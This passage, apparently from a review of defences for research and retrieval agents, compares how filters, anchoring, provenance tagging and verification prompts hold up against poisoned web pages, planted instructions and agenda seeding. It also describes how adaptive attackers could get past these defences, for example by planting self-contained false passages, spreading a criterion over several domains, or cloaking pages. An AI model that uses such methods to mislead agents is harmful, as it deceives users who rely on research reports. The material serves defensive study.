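| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 46% | 27% | 26% | 24% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | HotpotQA | 23% | 14% | 20% | 4% |
| | MuSiQue | 53% | 39% | 36% | 14% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 39% | 15% | 27% | 3% |

Spotlighting was the only defence that lowered the ASR in all twelve settings. RAGDefender worked best with WebThinker, where it cut the ASR on HotpotQA from 51% to 10% for QwQ. But the ASR rose on all three datasets when RAGDefender was used for ReAct with Qwen, and also when Sandwich was used with Llama. Each setting had 100 questions, so some of these rises could be due to chance, but the defences gave those agents no protection.

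RAGDefender's failures with Qwen are surprising because KidnapRAG's documents are close copies of each other. One possible reason is that a search for an invented name returns only planted documents. If a filter misses some of them, the agent has no genuine pages to read instead.

A lower ASR didn't always mean that the agent recovered. The next table gives accuracy on HotpotQA, with the last four columns showing accuracy under attack.

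| Agent and model | No attack | No defence | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 20% | 27% | 24% | 26% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 20% | 16% | 11% | 41% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 71% | 35% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 68% | 46% | 43% | 46% | 54% |

RAGDefender restored nearly all of QwQ's lost accuracy. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate against Llama by about two-thirds, but Llama's accuracy fell from 20% to 11%. The agent rarely produced the attacker's phrase, but it also rarely answered the question correctly. It may still have spent its searches on the invented name, as agents did when Choi and colleagues left out the document containing the phrase.

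Spotlighting is designed to stop commands, which KidnapRAG uses heavily. The Kern listing contains no commands, so Spotlighting would have nothing to neutralise. PoisonedRAG is closer to the Kern listing because it supplies false evidence. Under PoisonedRAG, Spotlighting changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points in three of the four HotpotQA settings, and raised it by ten points in the fourth, ReAct with Qwen.

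Choi and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the agents' reasoning up to the point where they retrieved the final document. On HotpotQA, it flagged none of KidnapRAG's runs for ReAct with Qwen, compared with 92% of PoisonedRAG's. For WebThinker with QwQ, it flagged 4% of KidnapRAG's runs and 45% of PoisonedRAG's. A search for an obscure quotation isn't harmful content, so a moderation tool is unlikely to flag it, even if it has little to do with the user's question.

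All of these defences examine the retrieved text or look for harmful wording, and none checks whether the agent's new query still serves the original question. Choi and colleagues list consistency checks across steps among the defences they didn't test. Root-query anchoring, proposed for deep research agents, comes closer to such a check.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from tests against attacks that weren't designed with the defence in mind. RobustRAG is the main exception, because its guarantee covers any text an attacker could write. But the guarantee holds only if the number of malicious passages stays within a limit, and a multi-step attack can exceed it. Once an agent searches for the Tessmark Catalogue, every result comes from the attacker, so a vote among the results unanimously favours the attacker's answer.

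*InceptionRAG* calls HODOR an adaptive defence, meaning the researchers designed it to counter their own attack. The paper doesn't report how HODOR performs when the attacker adapts in turn. An attacker's obvious move would be to plant several self-contained false passages, as PoisonedRAG does, and win the vote on questions that no genuine passage can answer alone.

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues likewise report no test against an attacker who tries to avoid HoG-GRAG's two warning signs. Such an attacker would pick a substitute whose next fact is already in the graph. The attacker would need to do some research and would have fewer wrong answers to choose from, but wouldn't need to plant any more text. Kumar's experiments on ordinary text contain no planted passages, so they can't show how well a sub-question check would work against a careless or an informed attacker.

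## Protecting the research plan and the report

A hop is easiest to check when it has one right answer, as "Who directed *Northern Lantern*?" does. Many sub-questions in a research plan have no single right answer, such as how the Corvik school influenced the film or how power stations score on an unfamiliar index. An agent that looks into one of these hasn't given a wrong answer that a checker could catch, so defences for research agents act at several other points, from the choice of sites to the finished report.

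### Blocking user-generated pages

The simplest defence against edited forum threads is to exclude forums from the search results. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Co-STORM by removing every result from the eight platforms they had counted as user-generated, then rerunning all 176 questions. This stops a WARP attack that edits a page on one of those platforms. The table shows what the reports lost as a result, in averages per report.

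| | All sites | User-generated sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The paper's abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, but the measured loss in quality is tiny. Zhang and colleagues argue that their measures would miss much of the harm. A small language model graded the reports, and its scores mostly reflect how well the agent's own model writes. The diversity score doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about first-hand accounts. That is plausible, since someone trying to cancel an Xfinity contract may want to hear from people who have done it. These limitations leave the harm from blocking largely unmeasured, so they don't show that it is large.

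Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages, so each report relied on fewer sources. The effect could be larger for OmniThink, which retrieves only about six pages per question.

A blocklist also misses sites that aren't on it, such as a smaller community forum that a WARP attacker could edit instead, or the three new domains where the agenda-seeding attacker publishes. Scoring sites by authority would help with these, but it would be weak against edits to a respected publisher's page. As Luo and colleagues point out, such scores use the publisher's identity as a stand-in for the truth of the content.

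### Screening the text

A finer filter would keep the forums and remove only the planted sentences. Zhang and colleagues estimated that having a language model judge each user-generated search result would increase the agents' model calls by 7% to 11%, and that judging every result would increase them by 33% to 61%. They don't report how many planted sentences this screening would catch.

They did test three detectors that need less computation and measure how predictable a language model finds the text. These can catch attacks that build passages by automated optimisation, because the results are often garbled. WARP's sentences are fluent, and snippets containing them were slightly more predictable than genuine ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.62 to 0.68, and only when predictable text was treated as suspicious. A filter that flags unpredictable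 text, as is usual, would tend to discard genuine forum posts and keep the attacker's.

Detectors of hidden instructions work better against the attacks they were built to catch. Luo and colleagues had a model inspect each page that their shopping agent fetched and discard any that tried to command an AI. It removed every page containing an instruction and no genuine pages. In runs with planted instructions, the detector reduced the number in which the attacker's product was the top pick from 5 of 160 to none. Against agenda seeding, it flagged nothing and changed no results, but it raised the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by about 69%.

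A false statement can look just like a true one, so a scanner can't identify it from the wording alone. "Ivo Kern directed *Northern Lantern*" has the same form as "Ada Moor directed *Northern Lantern*", and telling which is true requires outside knowledge. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) makes the same point about false statements planted in an agent's memory through ordinary conversation.

Training a detector to recognise instructions can make it worse at noticing false facts. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector trained to flag retrieved text containing instructions that conflict with the user's request. Training lowered its detection rate on PoisonedRAG's passages from 14.3% to 0.7%. The paper suggests that the untrained model sometimes flagged text because it was unusual, and that training led it to focus on commands.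 An operator still needs such a detector for attacks like KidnapRAG, but a page that passes it may not be accurate.

### Keeping the plan on the question

Root-query anchoring is meant to keep planted pages from changing the research plan once they have reached the agent. The version in *FORGE* stores the user's original question and inserts it into the agent's prompts when the agent writes sub-questions from what it has retrieved, and again when it summarises its findings and proposes the next round. These prompts therefore contain the original question alongside any slanted evidence.

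*FORGE* compared this with three older defences on ten questions, with five planted documents available. PRISM is the weighted share of a report's claims that match planted ones. The last column shows the quality score of the attacked reports.

| Defence | PRISM | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.500 |
| Removing unusually unpredictable text | 29.3% | 0.497 |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 0.489 |
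| Retrieving more documents | 23.9% | 0.506 |
| Root-query anchoring | 18.3% | 0.617 |

In the nuclear fusion example, anchoring cut the share of sub-questions that followed the planted storyline from 77% to 32%. Planted documents fell from 86% to 38% of those retrieved, even though the same documents were still available, as one would expect if the plan had been leading the agent to them. Anchoring also lowered the average PRISM score on two other agents, from 15.9% to 6.6% on DeerFlow and from 7.5% to 4.0% on Perplexica.

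These results are encouraging, but the test used only ten questions, so some of the differences in the table may be noise. For example, removing unpredictable text lowered PRISM by nine points even though the attack's documents were written to avoid that kind of filter.

Besides repeating the question, the new anchoring prompts ask for sub-questions that cover different aspects of the topic, such as other periods, regions, causes and contrasting cases. That request alone might lead the agent to more genuine pages. Testing the repeated question and the request for variety separately would show which of them helps.

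The quality scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *FORGE* attributes the rise to reports staying closer to the user's question, but it measured quality only under attack. It doesn't report how anchoring affects quality when nobody has planted anything, which is the situation most users would be in.

### A similarity threshold

Luo and colleagues tested a different kind of anchoring against agenda seeding. They used vectors that represent meaning to measure how similar each follow-up query was to the user's question, and deleted queries that scored below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 90% of follow-up queries in clean runs would be kept.

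The defence reduced the share of runs in which the agent searched for the invented criterion from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the attacker's product was the top pick in 20.0% of runs with or without the defence.

One reason is that a search for an invented measurement of power stations is still about power stations. Queries naming the invented measurement had a median similarity of 0.42 to the original question, compared with 0.60 for follow-up queries in clean runs, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The similarity threshold removed 39% of the queries about the invented measurement and 9% of normal ones. A stricter threshold would have caught more of the queries about the invented measurement, but it would also have deleted much of the agent's legitimate research. The agent had also often found the attacker's figures in its first round of searching, before there were any follow-up queries to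 delete.

Luo and colleagues describe their test as following *FORGE*, but the two differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result.

| | Repeating the question | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Changes the prompt that produces new sub-questions | Deletes queries after the model has written them |
| Attack tested | A false storyline spread over five documents | An invented buying criterion on three pages |
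| Effect of the attack on the plan | Pulls research towards the attacker's topic | Adds a criterion that seems relevant to the user's topic |
| Measure of harm | Share of the report's claims | Which product the agent ranks first |
| Result | 38.5% to 18.3% | 20.0% to 20.0% |

So the threshold's failure doesn't contradict *FORGE*'s result. Neither paper tests the prompt version against agenda seeding, but it may not help much, because reminding an agent that the user wants the best power station gives it no reason to ignore a measurement that supposedly determines which one is best. *FORGE* acknowledges the related weakness that an attacker can write documents that closely match the original question.

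A stricter approach is to fix the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. Developers use this to stop planted text from making an agent send emails or change files. Luo and colleagues object that a research agent is useful because it adjusts its plan to what it reads. For a short factual question, the agent could plan its steps in advance and leave a blank for the director's name, but it would still fill in that blank from the Kern listing.

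### Marking where a concept came from

Luo and colleagues propose a defence called provenance tagging, which lets the agent follow a new idea but limits how much the results can count. It works in three steps:

- Before each follow-up search, the system looks for a named concept in the query, meaning an acronym or a capitalised phrase of several words. If only one site among the pages read so far has mentioned that concept, the system tags the query.
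- It labels any page that the agent first reaches through a tagged query.
- It instructs the agent not to let a criterion or claim decide the conclusion if only labelled pages support it.

A search for the Tessmark Catalogue will return pages that mention it, so those pages don't independently confirm that the catalogue matters, no matter how many there are.

Tagging cut the attacker's success from 20.0% to 15.0% of runs. It removed eight bad recommendations and caused no new ones, and the agent still chose the correct product in every clean run. Tagging added a negligible number of tokens.

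The benefit is modest because the tag applied in only 21.2% of attacked runs. Once the agent has found the buying guide and the laboratory report on different domains, the system no longer treats the criterion as coming from one source, because two sites have mentioned it. An attacker can arrange this. When Luo and colleagues replaced the technical explainer with a second buying guide on another domain, tagging lowered the attack's success only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference of two runs. The change required no extra pages, and the undefended attack worked nearly as well as before.

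Tagging might have a different problem on multi-hop questions, where it could flag legitimate searches because a bridge entity often comes from a single page, particularly when the subject is obscure. If only the planted listing had mentioned Ivo Kern, the system would tag the search for his birthplace and label his genuine biography, as a defender would want. But it would also label Ada Moor's biography if only the film's page had mentioned her. Luo and colleagues measured a false-tagging rate of 3.8%, but on comparisons of well-reviewed products, where several sites mention most of the relevant names.

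### Asking for independent support

Luo and colleagues' most effective defence against agenda seeding was to prompt the agent to cross-check its sources, be suspicious of measurements and rankings that only a few sites or promotional ones reported, and base its conclusions on claims that several independent sources supported. The table compares this prompt with their other defences. Each percentage covers 160 runs, pooled over Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

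| Defence | Attacker's product is top pick | Best product is top pick, under attack | Best product is top pick, no attack | Tokens per clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 10,400 |
| Instruction detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 17,600 |
| Similarity threshold | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 10,300 |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% | 10,500 |
| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 10,700 |

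The prompt worked largely by making the agent recommend nothing. The agent named no top pick in 22.5% of attacked runs and 12.5% of clean runs. In attacked runs, it also chose the correct product less often than it had with no defence. DeepSeek lost the most, with correct picks in clean runs falling to 76.2%, although it had chosen the attacker's product in only 5% of runs before the prompt was added. Recommending nothing may be the right answer when a user asks about an untested supplement, but it is a nuisance when they want a power station.

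Bi and colleagues found that a cautionary prompt did less harm to answer quality in their tests with invented brands. The prompt lowered the rate at which exposed agents recommended the fake brand by about 13 percentage points on average. Without an attack, the ten models' average score for usefulness was 1.42 out of 2 both with and without the prompt. Under attack, every model's score fell, by 0.01 to 0.27 points. With the prompt, agents also made an average of 1.8 more searches or page visits per question and used about 25% more tokens. A judge scored these answers for general usefulness, so an answer that hedged could still score well, whereas Luo and colleagues required a single correct choice.

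The benefit varied greatly between models. When the planted pages seemed to corroborate each other, the prompt cut Kimi-K3's rate from 35.9% to 18.8%, but GPT-5.6-sol's only from 46.8% to 42.9%.

Bi and colleagues conclude that prompting increases verification but seldom leads to correction. In roughly 1,800 exposed runs with the prompt, they recorded only 17 corrections after a successful check. The overall fall in recommendations was more than ten times as large, so most of the benefit must have come in some other way, probably from agents being warier of the brand from the start. The count may also omit some corrections, because the logs for GPT-5.6-sol don't include the reasoning between its searches.

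Zhu and colleagues tested a similar instruction on DeerFlow, adding it to the user's request before the research began. It told the agent to rely on an important claim only if a primary source or several independent ones supported it, and otherwise to qualify the claim or leave it out. Adoption of the planted conclusion fell from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. The instruction has a gap, because a planted research paper that reports an invented result looks like a primary source.

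### Checking the finished report

Zhu and colleagues also tried checking the report after the research was done. A second agent, running on the same model, picks out the report's most important claims and searches for evidence on each. It keeps claims the evidence supports, corrects those the evidence contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, range over three models |
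|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% |
| Check after research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the instruction and the check worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. With Intern-S1-Pro, 62% of reports adopted the conclusion with both defences, compared with 57% with the instruction alone and 58% with the check alone. Each rate covers 100 tasks, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

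If the effect is real, Zhu and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The second agent searches the same collection as the first, which includes the planted documents. The instruction might lead the first agent to describe a false claim as uncertain, and the second might then look the claim up, find a planted paper and restore the claim as fact. A better test would give the second agent a collection without the planted documents, or at least a different search engine. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how many true claims these defences removed.

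Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to recognise a poisoned report from its text alone. They compared each poisoned report with the clean report on the same question and found an average similarity score of 0.86 to 0.89 across the three agents. Pairs of clean reports from the same group of questions scored only 0.72 to 0.80. The researchers conclude that filtering reports by their text is ineffective. The comparison is uneven because the clean pairs answered different questions or different wordings of the same question, which would make them less alike anyway. Two clean reports on the same question would be a fairer baseline. The conclusion is probably still right, since one added recommendation changes very little of a long report, and an operator wouldn't normally have a clean copy to compare it with.

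### What a citation check can confirm

A citation check, which compares a claim with the page cited for it, catches many ordinary errors. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that, for the strongest ones, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the cited pages were relevant. Only 39% to 77% of the claims matched what the cited pages said.

The WARP reports about Austin show the limit of citation checks. OmniThink praised an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, and Co-STORM recommended it. A citation check would reject OmniThink's claim because it cited other restaurants' websites, but would approve Co-STORM's equally false claim because it cited the poisoned forum thread.

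*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, gives separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether all the available evidence does. Its checker can't use additional sources to improve the first verdict. For Co-STORM's claim, the citation would count as supported, but the fact would probably lack sufficient evidence, because no genuine page mentions Sol Azteca. The second verdict is the useful one against poisoning, unless the attacker also wrote the additional sources.

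Even a genuine page may be the wrong kind of evidence. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) criticises existing citation checks for treating a source's quality as fixed, when it depends on the question. For example, a forum thread is a reasonable source on whether diners liked a restaurant but a poor one on whether a compound is safe to take.

An attacker can also make a website show one version of a page to research agents and another to people. A reader who follows the citation would find the harmless version and might assume the agent had made the claim up. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching each cited page again from an unrelated location and comparing the two copies. None of the 34 studies they reviewed examines this attack.
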